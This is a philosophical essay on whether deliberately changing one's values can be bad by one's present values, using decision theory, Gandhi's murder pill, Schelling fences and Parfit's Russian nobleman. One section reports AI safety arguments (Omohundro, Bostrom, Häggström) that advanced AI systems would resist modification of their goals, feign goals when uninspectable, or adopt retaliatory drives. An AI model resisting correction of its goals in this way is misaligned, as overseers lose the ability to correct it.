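# Can a deliberate change of values be bad by the values people hold now?

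## What the claim says and what it assumes

People sometimes try to change what they care about through religious practice, therapy or a new circle of friends, or by behaving for long enough like the person they would prefer to be. Philosophers and decision theorists disagree about whether to assess such a change by the values the person held before it, the values she holds afterwards, or some measure that depends on neither. Some writers argue that a deliberate change cannot be bad by the values a person already has, because she uses those values to choose it. They accept that a change caused by an accident or manipulation might be bad by those values.

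Take Marta, an accountant who cares a lot about her professional standing and very little about her neighbours. She wants to change this, partly because she is lonely and partly because she thinks a decent person would care more about them. So she joins the residents' association, starts visiting an elderly neighbour on Sundays and cancels her subscription to the trade magazine that prints the salary rankings. She expects that after a year or two she will care about her neighbours for their own sake and mind less about the rankings.

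The claim that Marta's change cannot be bad by her current values rests on a short argument:

1. When an agent changes her values on purpose, she chooses the change by the values she holds at the time.
2. Whatever an agent chooses by the values she holds at the time is not bad by those values.
3. So no change that an agent makes to her values on purpose is bad by the values she held before it.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Whether the premises are true depends on what it means to choose by one's values and on what "bad" means.

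### Values, preferences and expected utility

Marta values her first Sunday visits instrumentally, for the company they bring, and she values company intrinsically, for its own sake. If her plan works, she will also come to value the neighbour's welfare intrinsically. Only a change in what someone values intrinsically counts as a value change.

A change of mind about the facts does not count as a change of values. In *Preference Change* (2023), a survey of the decision theory on this subject, Strohmaier and Messerli describe a person who has no preference between two lottery tickets until she learns that the left one has won. She then wants the left one, but only because she still wants a winning ticket. They call a preference fundamental when no other preference of the agent grounds or justifies it, and derived when one does. News can alter fundamental preferences too. They describe a sociable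 person who loses the taste for company after receiving a letter about the death of a loved one. The letter gave that person no reason to think company was a poor means to something else.

The claim therefore assumes that people have fundamental preferences and that these can change. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that fundamental preferences never change. In their view, a heroin user has a constant taste for euphoria, which takes more heroin to produce as use goes on, and a follower of fashion has a constant taste for social distinction, which different clothes confer in different years. If they are right, Marta has only found a new way to get something she always wanted, and there is no value change to assess. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that heroin acts on the nervous system, where preferences reside, so we should expect it to alter some of them. They add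 that models with constant tastes often need special assumptions to keep the tastes constant. Their reply is convincing for drugs and brain damage, but less decisive for someone like Marta, because no known physical cause favours one description of her case over the other.

The claim also assumes a view of what a preference is. On the revealed-preference view, long common in economics, an agent strictly prefers A to B if and only if she never chooses B when A is also available. The second premise then follows almost automatically, since nobody could choose what she disprefers, but it means only that people choose what they choose. Strohmaier and Messerli treat preferences as mental states that cause choices when circumstances are favourable. On their view, a person's choice can differ from her preference, so the claim could be false.

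Decision theorists represent the strength of an agent's preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that she prefers A to B exactly when U(A) is greater than U(B). When she does not know what will happen, she calculates the expected utility of an act by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. In Strohmaier and Messerli's example, an applicant assigns 20 to making the effort and getting into a university, −10 to making the effort in vain, and 0 to not applying. She puts her chance of admission at 40 per cent. Applying has an expected utility of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, which is greater than the 0 for not applying, so she should apply.

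The same arithmetic works for a change of values once one settles whose utilities go into it. The rule behind the claim uses the present ones:

Make the change if EU_now(change) > EU_now(stay), where EU_now(change) = Σ P(s) × U_now(the outcome of changing in state s).

Here s ranges over the ways the world might be, and P(s) is the probability the agent gives to each. Suppose Marta thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that her plan will go well, which she now values at 10. In the other 30 per cent, she becomes so absorbed in the affairs of the street that she neglects her clients and loses her job, which she now values at −15. Staying as she is counts as 0. The plan's expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−15) = 2.5, so by the rule she should go ahead. If she neglects her clients, she will be acting on her new values, but the −15 comes from her old ones. An agent who follows the rule will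 therefore often keep her values as they are, as Gandhi would if someone offered him a pill that made him want to kill.

Strohmaier and Messerli cite a blunt statement of the rule by the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs, who wrote in 2020 that an agent whose utilities may change should maximise expected utility using her current beliefs and utilities. They suggest one could support the rule by arguing that, if decision theory is about fitting means to ends, it makes no sense to choose means to ends that one has dropped or has not yet adopted.

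### Four ways for a change to be bad

Someone who calls Marta's change bad by her current values might mean that she disapproves of it, on balance, when she chooses it. The argument is strongest on this reading. If her choice follows her overall ranking, she ranks changing at least as high as staying, so it would be a contradiction to say that she disapproves on balance. But not every intentional choice follows the person's overall ranking. People sometimes knowingly act against their own better judgment. A man who deliberately sets out to dull his conscience because it makes him miserable may think, as he does it, that he ought not to. A person may also have no ranking of becoming a different sort of person against remaining the sort she is, and then her choice doesn't follow one.

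A different objection is that the change turns out badly. Suppose Marta loses her job, which had a 30 per cent chance of happening. By the utility function she used, the result is −15, worse than staying as she was, even though she calculated correctly. She may be content by then, but her contentment reflects her later values, and the claim was about her earlier ones. A defender can answer that people choose gambles, not results, and that a good gamble is still a good choice when it loses. That is true of the choice, but it doesn't make the change a success. The objection doesn't depend on hindsight either. A friend who knows that the residents' association is full of feuds can tell Marta beforehand that her project will go badly by her current values. She may still go ahead deliberately, guided by those values, because she has the probabilities wrong.

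A successful change can also set back some of Marta's particular values. The 10 points for success might be 14 for company and decency minus 4 for lost professional standing. The change is then bad if judged by her ambition alone. This is consistent with both premises, because the rule concerns only the sum. One can refuse to call an accepted loss "bad", but it is still a loss, since after the change Marta will not strive for professional standing as she does now.

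Finally, Marta might have rejected the change if she had reflected on it. Suppose she made her plan in the week after the association's chairman flattered her, and would have dropped it if she had spent an hour honestly asking herself why she wanted it. In that hour she would have relied on values she already has. If her current values include what she would stand by after considering a desire, its origins and its alternatives (philosophers call this reflective endorsement), then she has deliberately chosen something bad by her current values. The argument cannot rule this out, because its first premise concerns only the values that guided her choice.

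The part of the claim that remains true is narrow. If an agent's choice follows her overall preferences, then at the time she chooses, she does not rank the change below staying the same. She may still be wrong about what the change will do, lose something she values highly, or choose something she would have refused after an hour's thought.

### Side effects and groups

Marta intends to care less about the rankings. Her colleague Tom accepts a promotion for the salary, knowing from others' experience that the job will probably make him care more about status and less about his friends. He foresees this change but doesn't intend it. The claim covers only intentional changes, but the expected-utility rule doesn't distinguish them from changes that are only foreseen. It counts everything the agent expects to follow from an act, whether or not she wants it. So if the rule permits Marta's change,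 it also permits Tom's. Yet Tom would give something up to avoid his change, because by his values it is a drawback, even though the salary and the change together are worth having. Something similar can be true of an intended change, when a person changes her values only to get something else.

The argument also assumes a single chooser. When a majority decides to change what a whole group values, the first premise is true of the majority, but members of the minority can object by values they currently hold. Talk of "our values" tends to obscure this. In a LessWrong discussion titled *Value Deathism*, one participant argued that any change in the values of future agents, sudden or gradual, means a future less good by our values than it could have been. Another asked whether "our values" meant those of educated people in the modern West, as opposed to those of the ancient Greeks or medieval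 Islam, or a core that all civilisations so far have shared. A change could be a disaster by modern Western values and leave the shared core untouched. A society that changes its own values has to decide whose values count as "ours" before it can apply the current-values standard.

### The dispute over "value drift"

Much of the argument about deliberate change uses the word "drift", which suggests a change that nobody directs. The word circulated in online rationalist discussion from about 2010. People in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways of helping others, then adopted it to describe a worry about themselves.

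Savoie (2018), in *Empirical data on value drift*, used "value drift" to mean a loss of motivation to do altruistic things. The post's opening part, *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift*, excludes a mere switch from one cause to another. Savoie looked at 38 acquaintances from an early year in the movement. Of the 16 who had been giving roughly half of their income or effort, 9 were still doing so after five years, as were 8 of the 22 who had been giving about a tenth. This is a convenience sample, and it records what people did, which is at best a rough guide to what they valued. Todd (2020), in *Review of 'value drift' estimates, and several new estimates*, warned against comparing such figures because the samples differ so much in how engaged people were. Savoie's remarks on why people drifted bear more directly on deliberate change. New jobs, new cities, marriages and children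 played a large part, and most of those Savoie spoke to had earlier felt very confident of staying altruistic. They chose the job or the marriage, but few of them can have chosen the loss of motivation, or even foreseen it.

Critics within the movement objected that this usage is one-sided, since nobody calls it drift when someone's values change and she becomes an effective altruist. A fall in donations also doesn't always reflect a change in values, since a donor may stop giving because she has taken a pay cut to work for a charity. Jurczyk (2019), in *Value drift in the effective altruism movement*, combined the broad and narrow senses, defining drift as a change in one's values, particularly a move from altruistic values towards socially conventional ones. Some writers instead reserve "drift" for a change that alters the person's idealised values, meaning what she would value if she thought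 her present values through under good conditions. On their usage, someone who reasons her way out of a prejudice has not drifted, but a deliberate change can be drift if it takes her away from what she would have concluded under those conditions.

The claim about deliberate change fits another definition, in which drift is a change of values that the person did not choose on the basis of her earlier values. Deliberate drift is then impossible by definition, but this doesn't settle whether a deliberate change can be bad.

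It can also be hard to tell which changes are deliberate. In a 2019 forum discussion, *Is value drift net-positive, net-negative, or neither?*, one respondent sorted value changes by their causes: careful thought about two conflicting values, a blow to the head, years of propaganda, and an unconscious discovery that some opinion carries high status. The respondent suspected that careful thought was rarely the true cause, and that most changes credited to it came from propaganda or self-deception. This is an opinion without data behind it, but if it is even partly right, people will often sincerely but wrongly believe that they chose a change by their own values, and the first premise will be false of them.

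### Standards for judging a change

By the current-values standard, a change is good or bad according to the values held before it. Someone who applies this standard can still care about their later self. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine a man, Luke, who realises that he will one day prefer fishing to work. The standard permits him to start saving for that now because he already cares what he will want, but it also permits him to save less because he resents the idler he will become and wants to thwart him.

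The later-values standard is to evaluate a change by the values the person holds afterward. Applying it respects the person who has to live with the result, but successful brainwashing easily meets the standard. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes using a weighted average of the utilities of a person's past, present and future selves, which raises the question of how to set the weights.

Others appeal to idealised values, the values someone would hold with full information and after careful reflection. By this standard, Marta's ill-considered week and her false beliefs about the association would both count against her plan. The difficulty is that people may reflect in different ways and end up with different values.

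The remaining option is to judge the change by a standard independent of anyone's values, by which a person's earlier and later values could both be mistaken. A slaveholder who came to find slavery abhorrent would have changed for the better, whatever he had thought before. Strohmaier and Messerli doubt that objective facts about which values are better settle every comparison, and give the choice between studying business and studying art as an example. Their doubt is reasonable for careers and for much of what Marta is weighing, but it has much less force for slavery.

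## Gandhi and the pill that would make him want to kill

The example of Gandhi and the pill comes from writing about artificial intelligence. Around 2006, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, was responding to the idea that a machine with access to its own program would change its motives. He replied that being able to change one's motives doesn't give one a motive to do it. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently preferred that other people not die. In the version that later spread online, someone offers the pill to Gandhi, who knows that it would make him want to kill people and that he would then kill some. He refuses it because he doesn't want people to die.

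Once the pill had worked, Gandhi would be glad he took it, so the change would be a success by the later-values standard. He refuses because he is still a pacifist when he decides. The LessWrong contributor erratio, who wrote about the case in 2010, stipulated that the pill would make murder seem acceptable to Gandhi but leave his other values unchanged. He would still have good reason to refuse, but because he would remain much the same man, it is harder to explain the refusal by saying that the pill would replace him with a stranger.

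### Why an agent would keep its goals

Gandhi's reason applies to almost any goal an agent could have. The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. In a talk the same year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined an agent that loves books until an arsonist's suggestion leaves it with the goal of burning them. The agent would then keep working against what it used to pursue, because a change of goals alters everything an agent does from then on.

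The philosopher Bostrom (2012) made the argument general in *The Superintelligent Will*. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later, so whatever the goal is, the agent has a reason now to prevent changes to it. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity and applies it only to final goals, which are the things an agent values for their own sake. An intelligent agent will constantly revise its subgoals as it learns more about how to get what it wants.

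Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, applies this reasoning to a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. If someone suggests that it preserve ecosystems instead, the machine will choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, regardless of the merits of ecosystems. That will nearly always be its current goal. In the same way, Gandhi judges the pill by his current values, so the killings count against taking it even though he would later enjoy them.

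A deliberate change of values will not be bad by an agent's current values if the agent knows what the change will do, ranks its options consistently and acts on the ranking. But the argument for this depends mainly on the fact that such an agent would seldom want to change its values.

Omohundro expects capable machines to come close to meeting these conditions. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste its resources driving in circles, so it has a reason to make its preferences consistent. It also has a reason to study itself closely before altering its program, since a slight accidental change to its goals could make it behave badly, by its current values, for the rest of its existence. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, add that a partly irrational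 AI would achieve more of almost any goal by making itself rational. The exceptions they give are cases where others would treat it worse for being rational, or where its goal includes being irrational.

Bostrom remarks that humans, by contrast, often seem happy to let their final goals drift. He suggests that this might often be because they don't know precisely what those goals are.

The condition about knowledge can fail even for a very careful agent. The philosopher Nick Land proposed a different pill for Gandhi, one that would vastly increase his intelligence but might also lead him to revise his values in ways nobody could predict. Only someone who has taken the pill could think the revision through. Gandhi could still calculate an expected utility beforehand, but the probabilities he used would be close to guesses. If he came to despise pacifism after taking the pill, his choice might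 have been reasonable, but the result would still be terrible by the values he held when he made it.

The argument also depends on what the goal is about. Omohundro describes a chess robot with an internal counter that records its wins. If its goal is to make the number on the counter as large as possible, it can stop playing and simply increase the number, but it has no reason to do that if its goal is to win games. Similarly, if Gandhi valued only being at peace with his own conduct, a pill that made him feel at peace with killing would serve his values very well. His refusal makes sense only because he values other people's lives and not his good opinion of himself.

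Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reject the view that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent can do this for as long as it has a goal, and no longer needs to once it has dropped the goal. So there is no moment at which it irrationally fails to pursue a goal it has. They accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and deny only that abandoning it is irrational.

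Their argument is most convincing for someone who simply stops caring about something. It is less convincing for the pill, because Gandhi decides whether to take it before his values change. He is still a pacifist at that point, so he still has a pacifist's reason to refuse. If they are right, their conclusion further weakens the claim about deliberate change, because a fully rational agent could then abandon a goal on purpose even though the result was worse by that goal.

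Southan and colleagues also point out that an agent who believes killing is wrong might have a moral reason not to turn himself into a killer. The argument for keeping one's goals cannot rely on this reason, because that argument is supposed to apply to any goal. The moral reason may explain much of the appeal of Gandhi's example. A contented murderer offered a pill that would make him a pacifist has the same instrumental reason to refuse as Gandhi has, but most people would hope he took it. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro says that a chess robot would resist someone who tried to make it care about checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. The argument explains why agents tend to keep their values but gives no reason to think those values are worth keeping.

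### When changing a goal serves the goal

Bostrom lists several situations in which an agent would deliberately change its final goals. In one, others can see the agent's goals, and potential partners may refuse a profitable deal because they expect the agent to break its side once doing so benefits it. The agent can get the deal by coming to value keeping its commitments for their own sake and letting the partners verify this. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) gives the same example. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a more menacing version, in which an agent adds to its utility function a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even if retaliating does the agent great harm, and then shows its enemies the change. If the threat deters them, the agent never has to retaliate.

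An agent may also change its goals because it wants to please or frustrate others who care about them, or because part of its utility function takes up a lot of memory and will almost never affect a decision. Omohundro adds the odd case of an agent that wants its stored utility function to be zero for as long as possible, which it can achieve only by overwriting the function.

Bostrom's remaining exception, the most familiar in human life, is an agent with a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming someone motivated by compassion. Marta has a goal like this because she thinks a decent person would care more about her neighbours, so when she changes, she gets something she already wanted.

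In many of these cases, the agent would give up less by keeping its old goal and acting as if it had the new one. Bostrom makes this point about an agent that considers becoming altruistic because its choice would be evidence of how similar agents choose. It could get the same result by choosing at each moment as an altruist would. The agent has to actually change its goal when others can inspect it and would notice a pretence, as in another of Häggström's scenarios, where a much more intelligent being that can read the paperclip machine's source code orders it to change its goal. People are harder to read, so they have less reason to change sincerely and more opportunity to pretend.

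All these changes are good, on balance, by the goals the agent had when it made them, though they may still set those goals back. Omohundro suggests that a very poor system might accept payment for altering its goals to promote a marketer's products, that a defeated military system would rather have its goals partly rewritten than be destroyed, and that a criminal system might agree to care about the law to stay out of prison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that by the defeated system's present goals a future in which it keeps them intact is worth 100, one with the rewritten goals is worth 40, and destruction is worth 0. The victor has removed the first option, so the system rightly accepts the rewriting, but it has still lost 60 compared with the day before. Whether the change counts as bad depends on what it is compared with, and under the expected-utility rule the agent compares it only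 with the options it has left.

A similar question arises when someone is offered a benefit for changing their values, with no threat involved. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a post on welfare and desire, considers a man called Arneson who could take a pill that replaces his desires with ones that are easier to satisfy. He would have no false beliefs about his new life. If all that matters is how satisfied he feels over his lifetime, he should take it. Even if frustrating his original desires is bad for him, we can stipulate that the new satisfactions outweigh that harm. But the gain comes from satisfying his new desires, while the loss comes from frustrating his original ones. Someone who cares about finishing a piece of research, and happily exchanges that for a love of something easier, is better off in one respect, but the research is still unfinished.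 As with Marta's ambition, that is a loss even if the exchange is good on balance.

Gandhi, too, might gain from taking the murder pill. erratio imagines a serial killer hiding under Gandhi's bed, and then a case in which Gandhi is the only person who can kill a researcher about to complete a dangerous AI. In the second case, whether he should take the pill depends on what kind of pacifist he is. If he wants as few people as possible to die, he should take it, kill the researcher and have someone lock him up afterwards. If he cares about never killing anyone himself, he should refuse whatever the consequences. Many people who call themselves pacifists have probably never had to decide which of these they mean, and until they do, their current values don't settle whether the pill would be bad.

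### A million dollars a pill

Scott Alexander (2012), in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, divided Gandhi's single choice into small steps. His Gandhi turns down the original pill even for $1 million. Then someone offers him $1 million to take a pill that reduces his reluctance to murder by only one per cent. He would still be very unlikely to hurt anybody, and the money could save lives if he gave it to charity. Gandhi accepts, and then he gets the same offer again.

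Suppose Gandhi decides, after careful thought, to take five pills and no more, because 95 per cent is the lowest level of pacifism at which he can be sure of living by his ideals. After the fifth pill, the decision about a sixth belongs to a man who cares a little less about pacifism and doesn't mind going down to 90. If Gandhi is comfortable at every stage with becoming five per cent more murderous, he will keep taking pills until he is killing people in the streets of Delhi.

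It seems that Gandhi should refuse even the first pill, but Alexander finds that odd too, since the pill is nearly free money and Gandhi may behave just as he did before. He suggests that Gandhi set a limit and commit to it. Alexander calls this limit a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of an arbitrary point that takes on special importance because people treat it as a boundary. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. If he doesn't trust himself to keep that oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth.

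Alexander thinks ordinary life has the same structure whenever taking one step also changes a person's opinion about the next. He describes starting a computer game in the evening, intending to stop at midnight. At midnight he cares a lot about playing for ten more minutes and very little about being tired tomorrow, so he plays until 12:10. The same reasoning then takes him to 12:20, and so on until sunrise. The passing of time changes his preferences, as the pills change Gandhi's. Midnight is a good fence because it is a round number, but by 12:01 it is too late to use it, and he has little reason to stop at 12:10 rather than 12:20.

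### The sums for a hundred pills

An invented example shows how far a series of reasonable steps can take someone from what he wanted at the start. Suppose there are 100 pills and the payment for each is worth 1 to Gandhi. By his original values, pill number k does harm of 0.02k, so the harm is 0.02 for the first pill, 1 for the 50th and 2 for the 100th. The harm grows because a Gandhi who is slightly less reluctant to kill is hardly dangerous, but each further loss of reluctance makes a killing more likely. Each pill also makes him mind the harm less, so after j pills he gives it (100 − j) per cent of its original weight.

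By his original values, taking n pills is worth

V(n) = n − 0.02 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = n − 0.01 × n × (n + 1).

This total rises until the 49th pill. The 50th costs exactly what it pays, and every pill after that costs more than it pays.

Now suppose that Gandhi looks only one pill ahead. By his original values pill k does harm of 0.02k, but after k − 1 pills he counts only (101 − k)/100 of it, so the harm he counts is 0.02k × (101 − k)/100. This is greatest for the 50th pill (1 × 0.51) and the 51st (1.02 × 0.50), at 0.51 each. The 100th does harm of 2, but he counts only one per cent of that, or 0.02. Each pill gains him 1, which is always more than the harm he counts, so he takes them all. By his original values the result is V(100) = 100 − 101 = −1, which is worse than if he had never started.

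A Gandhi who can foresee his later choices does better. He works backwards from the end. With 99 pills taken he would certainly take the last one, and with 98 taken he would take both of the remaining two. So he asks, for each earlier point, whether he would rather stop there or go all the way to 100:

- After 10 pills, the remaining 90 pay 90. By his original values they do harm of 101 − 1.1 = 99.9, and he now counts 90 per cent of that, which is 89.91. He would go on to the end.
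- After 9 pills, the remaining 91 pay 91. They do harm of 101 − 0.9 = 100.1, and he counts 91 per cent of that, which is about 91.09. He would stop.

Once he has taken 10 or more pills, he would carry on to 100. So the ninth pill is the last he can safely take, and he stops there with V(9) = 9 − 0.9 = 8.1.

If he can bind himself beforehand, he can choose the best stopping point. Stopping at 50 gives him V(50) = 50 − 25.5 = 24.5.

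| How Gandhi chooses | Pills taken | Payments | Harm by his original values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one pill ahead | 100 | 100 | 101 | −1 |
| Foresees his later choices | 9 | 9 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Binds himself to stop at 50 | 50 | 50 | 25.5 | 24.5 |

The loss in the first row is small because of the numbers in the example. If pill k did harm of 0.03k, a Gandhi who looked one pill ahead would still take all 100 and end up at −51.5, since he would never count the harm from any one pill as more than about 0.77. At 0.04k he would refuse the 44th pill, because the harm would have grown faster than his concern had shrunk. So not every series of small changes ends in disaster, and the danger is greatest when the harm rises slowly enough for the person to get used to it.

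### What a series of approvals adds up to

When Gandhi looks one pill ahead, he chooses each change intentionally, and none is bad on balance by the values he holds just before it. The claim about deliberate change can offer him only this stepwise endorsement. By the values he started with, the whole series is still worse than doing nothing. These judgments don't contradict each other, because he gives each of the 100 approvals with slightly different values. By the time he gives the last one, he counts harm at one per cent of its original weight and would score the series at about 99.

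A defender of the claim can reply that this Gandhi was careless. He originally objected strongly to becoming a murderer, and with some foresight he would have stopped at nine pills or bound himself to stop at 50. Foresight and binding are both ways of acting on current values, so the defender can conclude that the claim holds because an agent who uses them properly will not gradually become something his original values condemn.

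This is a good reply, but it narrows the claim. The original argument was about any change that an agent makes on purpose, including taking each of the 100 pills. The reply defends only an agent who considers the whole series before he starts and can predict how much he will care about killing after each pill. Few people can predict their own values that well. In *The tale of Gandhi and the devil*, a story on the Effective Altruism Forum, an elderly Gandhi can have money for good causes in exchange for 20 per cent of his goodness. He estimates that the good deeds he might no longer manage and the minor bad ones he might commit are negligible beside what the money could do. He refuses anyway, because he suspects a trap that he can't see. That is sensible for someone who knows that his estimate could be badly wrong and that he might not mind the error afterwards.

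Foresight alone isn't enough either. In the example, it gets Gandhi 8.1, about a third of what he can get by binding himself. And binding works only if he can't undo it later. Once he has taken 50 pills, he can earn another 50 by taking the rest. The harm from those pills would be 75.5 by his original values, but he now counts only half of it, or 37.75. He would therefore gain 12.25 by breaking his oath, and he would be acting on his current values. The original Gandhi has to overrule his later self, much as the young Russian nobleman in a well-known philosophical example tries to overrule his older self. Whole societies face the same difficulty when each revision of their rules changes what people think of the next one.

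In a LessWrong exchange about using fences against value drift, one participant objected that a fence keeps a person acting as his earlier values favoured but does not preserve those values, so someone who changes anyway suffers under rules he no longer believes in. Another replied that people strengthen a value by acting on it and weaken it by making exceptions. Both can be right, depending on the case. Gandhi's oath preserves his values because it stops him from taking the pills that would change them. A pledge to keep giving to charity, however, may keep the money coming from someone who has stopped caring about the cause, or it may help him to keep caring.

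### Which traits people would change with a pill

Psychologists have asked people a milder version of Gandhi's question. In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (2008), Riis, Simmons and Goodwin ran four studies on whether young, healthy people would take drugs to improve their own social, emotional and cognitive traits. Participants were much less willing to improve traits that people consider fundamental to who they are, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as the ability to concentrate. According to *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), a Mind Hacks blog post about the research, people rated reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness at the less fundamental end, followed by ability in foreign languages and mathematics.

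This resembles Gandhi's refusal on a smaller scale, but the argument for keeping one's goals doesn't explain it well. A shy person who became comfortable in company would usually be better placed to get what she already wants, such as friends or a better job. By that argument, she should welcome the drug as much as one that helped her concentrate. If she hesitates, she may want to stay the person she is for its own sake. That would be a final goal about her own character, like the wish to become compassionate in Bostrom's list, except that it favours staying the same. It would also be one of her current values, so the change could be bad by those values even if it helped her with everything else.

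Moral disapproval doesn't seem to explain the reluctance. Riis and colleagues found that people's views on whether an enhancement was morally acceptable strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it themselves. The evidence is limited because all four studies come from one team and measured willingness, which may differ from what people would do if offered the drug.

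The researchers also varied the advertising. When a tagline presented a drug as enabling a person's fundamental self rather than enhancing it, people became more interested in changing a fundamental trait and no longer preferred to change less fundamental ones. The tagline changed whether they saw the result as a departure from themselves, not what the drug would do, and they seem to have relied heavily on that impression in deciding whether they wanted the change.

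## The Russian nobleman and the advance directive

Gandhi has to agree before anyone can change his values, but people more often lose their values just by getting older, and some expect it. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will automatically give the land away. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that her husband is only his corrupted later self.

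The young man foresees this change and dreads it. He doesn't choose it, so the claim about deliberate change doesn't cover it, and it is plainly bad by the current-values standard. Suppose he signs the document at 25 and asks his wife to revoke it at 45. A future in which he keeps the land is a failure by the values he holds at 25, even if he is content. By the later-values standard, the same future is a success and the document was a youthful mistake. Signing the document won't keep him a socialist, but it should get the peasants their land even if he stops caring about them.

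It is less clear whether his wife should keep her promise. Parfit thinks that the person we made a promise to can normally release us from it. If a smoker makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, the friend can ignore the smoker's later begging, but only because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement. The landowner's judgement is clear at 45. The young man did tell his wife to ignore later requests, but a person can normally withdraw that instruction too. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order, and then orders them to retreat, they should retreat. So the wife can think herself bound only if the man she promised is in some sense not the man who is now asking. Parfit finds this belief reasonable because he thinks that a person's identity over time consists in psychological connections, which can weaken until it makes sense to speak of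 a new self.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that if the landowner is a new self, the young man has given away someone else's inheritance, even though Parfit accepts that nobody can commit another self by a promise. Twenty years will have changed the wife too, and if she is also a new self, she never made the promise. Beck adds that marriage vows usually end with a spouse's death, so if losing his ideals amounts to the young man's death, she is his widow, whereas the document requires his wife's consent. Parfit could say that both have changed only in part, but Beck points out that the landowner would then keep part of his right to release her.

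These are good objections to the binding, but they don't count against the young man's opinion of the change. The change could be bad by his values even if he has no right to control what the landowner does. Sebo (2014) argues in *The Just Soul* that even a person's day self and night self can owe each other justice. If so, binding oneself raises some of the same moral questions as binding another person.

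### Why today's values?

Apart from any question of promises, the landowner can also ask why the values he has today should outrank the ones he will have tomorrow, if every moment is "now" to the person living through it. At 25 his present values were socialist, and at 45 he values the estate. By the expected-utility rule, the young man should sign the document and the older man should look for a way out of it. The rule applies to each man's own choices, but it gives his wife no reason to side with either.

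Parfit approaches this by comparing two theories of what people have reason to do. According to the self-interest theory, each person has most reason to do whatever will be best for himself over his whole life. If getting what he wants is what is best for him, he should give equal weight to what he wants at every age. Parfit prefers the present-aim theory, which derives a person's reasons from what he wants or values when he acts. It has three versions:

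- **Instrumental:** he has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil his present desires.
- **Deliberative:** what matters is what he would want now if he knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and was free from distorting influences.
- **Critical:** some desires are irrational and give him no reason to act, and rationality may require him to have others.

Parfit defends the critical version. His example of an irrational pattern of concern is a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way unless they fall on a Tuesday. The man would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday.

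The first two versions don't settle the conflict between the young man and the landowner, as long as both are thinking clearly. The critical version might. Parfit leaves open whether rationality requires people to care about the needs of others. If it does, the landowner has a reason to help the peasants that doesn't depend on what he wants at 45 or wanted at 25.

In 1970 the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that if someone will have a reason to want something later, he already has a reason to promote it. This is plausible in everyday cases. A woman who has just eaten has a reason to pack lunch for tomorrow. The argument relies on her thinking of herself as the same person tomorrow. *Nagel's Internalism*, a chapter on his theory, objects that this doesn't make her later interests the same as her present ones, because a person can change her mind about centrally important matters without becoming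 someone else. The objection also counts against how the young Russian talks, since he treats a change of ideals as if it were his death.

Parfit answers the demand for neutrality with an analogy between "now" and "I". Everyone is "I" to himself, but most people think that a man may care more about his own projects than about a stranger's. If so, the fact that every moment is "now" when it comes doesn't show that he must care equally about what he values at every time. Anyone who insists on neutrality between times should explain why it doesn't extend to people. Parfit says that Nagel's early argument, if it worked, would also require neutrality between people, though Nagel later accepted that a reason can belong to one person and not to others. Neutrality between both times and people would hardly help the landowner, since he would have to weigh his wish to keep the estate against the wishes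 of everyone who works on it.

The analogy is a good defence of someone who acts on his present values, but it applies equally to the young man and the landowner, so it can't show that either deserves to win.

### Outgrown wishes and lasting ideals

Parfit also tests neutrality between times on his own past. From the age of 7 to 24, he wanted most of all to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. By the time he wrote the book, he had no desire to be one, although he thought no less of poetry. If desires from every part of a life count equally, he had a strong reason to start writing poems, which most people would find hard to believe. But Parfit asks why a future desire, which isn't present either, should have full weight if a desire can lose its weight because it is past.

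This helps the young Russian discount what he will want at 45, but it works against him later, when his socialism is the past desire. Giving up poetry for another career was a bad outcome by the values Parfit had at 17, but he was still free to do it. If the Russian's ideals have a stronger claim than Parfit's early values did, it can't be because they came first.

Many desires apply only if we still have them when the time comes to act. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises usually wants to do so only if she still feels like it then. Tastes are mostly like this, because the point of satisfying them is enjoyment. Ideals are not conditional in this way. The young Russian presumably thinks that the peasants need the land or have a right to it, and neither depends on how he will feel at 45.

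Nagel describes a man who now values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, but who believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. If these are only preferences, he might prudently keep open the option of a respectable middle age. If he is convinced that his future values are worthless, he can refuse to give them any weight. Parfit argues that, even in this second case, the self-interest theory implies that the man should hesitate to sign a petition that might embarrass his conservative later self, and should give what he considers worthless the same weight as what he considers justified. Parfit calls this clearly irrational.

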